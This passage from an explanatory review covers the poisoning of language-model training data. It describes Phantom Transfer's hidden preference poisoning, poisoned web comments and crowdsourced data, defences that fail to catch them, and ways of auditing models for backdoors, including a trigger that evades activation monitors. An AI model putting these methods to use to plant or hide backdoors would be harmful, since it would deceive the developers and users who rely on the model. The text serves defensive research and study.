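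Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, produced poisoned training data that reads like normal text. They told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief, but other models fine-tuned on them began naming the target as their favourite. The method builds on work by Cloud and others, in which a model passed on a preference through lists of numbers, but only to models from the same family. Phantom Transfer worked even when the two models came from different companies.

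Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences, including removing 10% of the examples at random for comparison. In another, they told a model exactly how the attack worked and asked it to find the poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, after training on data from Google's Gemma 3, named the target when asked about its favourites.

| Target | 10% removed at random | Filtered by an informed model | Every answer paraphrased |
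|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The filters based on word counts or a judging model flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data, though they had caught every poisoned example in a more conventional backdoor dataset. Paraphrasing worked better than the researchers' summary suggests, especially on the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, where it cut the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24%. A classifier reduced the Stalin figure to zero but left the others between 34% and 56%, even though it was trained on examples of the poison for these same four targets, an advantage a real defender wouldn't have.

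The researchers suspect that models share subtle associations from pretraining, so that certain phrasing can point towards a target without naming it. Open-ended requests, which give the first model more freedom in its wording, produced stronger poison.

This attack is a poor fit for someone who can add only a few examples to a dataset. In the main tests, every training example was poisoned, and when the researchers mixed in clean ones, the result depended on the proportion of poisoned examples. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. A developer is more at risk when fine-tuning on a complete dataset from an untrusted supplier.

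Filters can also miss smaller amounts of poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones in a set of maths problems. Most filters found none of them, and even the best missed more than half. The poisoned examples didn't stand out because they looked like ordinary questions and answers on the right subject.

### Filtering by source

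Filters often can't recognise poison from its content, so developers could give more weight to who was able to write it. Graf and colleagues suggest having extraction software separate comments from a page's main text, then delete them or filter them more strictly. Deleting all comments would block the route they studied without requiring anyone to identify false claims.

Removing all user comments would also throw away a lot of useful text. User posts are the main content on forums and question-and-answer sites, and developers value them enough to build training sets from Reddit. A developer could keep comments only from well-moderated sites, but its software would first have to find the comments on each page. More than a quarter of the pages with comments in the study had forms that the researchers could describe only as generic, and extraction software might miss some of these.

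Provenance-aware filtering gives less weight to text from sources that outsiders can easily alter, such as pages that accept comments without an account. It could also give less weight to new websites, though that wouldn't stop an attacker who owns an established site or has bought an old domain.

Developers could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag new comments. A new comment is weak evidence of poisoning by itself, because honest people also add comments between crawls. Similar claims appearing on thousands of unrelated pages in the same month would be much more suspicious. Graf and colleagues proposed these measures but didn't test how much poison they would remove or how they would affect the resulting model.

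Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and removing repetitive comments. Because WordPress runs about 85% of pages with comments, safer default settings there could protect a large part of the web. Developers of models for less widely used languages have more reason to worry, since an attacker needs fewer comments to make up a large share of the text available in those languages.

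### Auditing the trained model

If poison gets through, a developer may still detect it in the finished model. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models simple questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had GPT-5 judge whether anything seemed wrong. GPT-5 flagged the models that always favoured Reagan in 100% of tests, but also flagged a clean model in 30%. This method worked much less well when the bias appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated tool that questions a model at length, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, with or without a trigger.

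To confirm a backdoor, testers usually need to find the trigger. Microsoft built a scanner that tries to make a model repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for recurring fragments that might be triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it flagged 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed harmful output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context, possibly including a company's name that appears in many different file paths.

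People who download a model often have no clean copy to compare it with. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides a set of poisoned models for testing ways to find triggers without such a copy. Some of the models did unusually well or badly on tests of truthfulness, and poisoning made models easier to trick into harmful answers in general. Testers reported fewer false triggers when they took these side effects into account. But they can't count on such clues, since the agents Hu and colleagues poisoned performed normally on capability tests.

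Testers with access to a model's weights can also examine its internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers trained on this activity predicted with high accuracy when certain backdoored models were about to misbehave. Researchers had built those models for research, and other backdoors may work differently inside. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, an open model trained from pretraining to switch from English to French when it sees a harmless trigger. Through most of the later layers, classifiers still identified the text as English, so a monitor looking for early signs of French would have missed the switch.

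Hu and colleagues recommend checking agents' actions before they happen. Software can run an agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, block unapproved commands, and require a person to confirm risky ones. This can stop a harmful command whether it came from poisoned training data, a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake. It wouldn't help with belief poisoning, where the harm is in the answer itself.

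Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, as the Gaperon and Apertus projects have done, so they don't have to rely on small models to predict what will happen in big ones. If developers added the test material to copies of web pages before filtering, they could measure in a single training run how much of it reached the model and whether post-training removed its effect.
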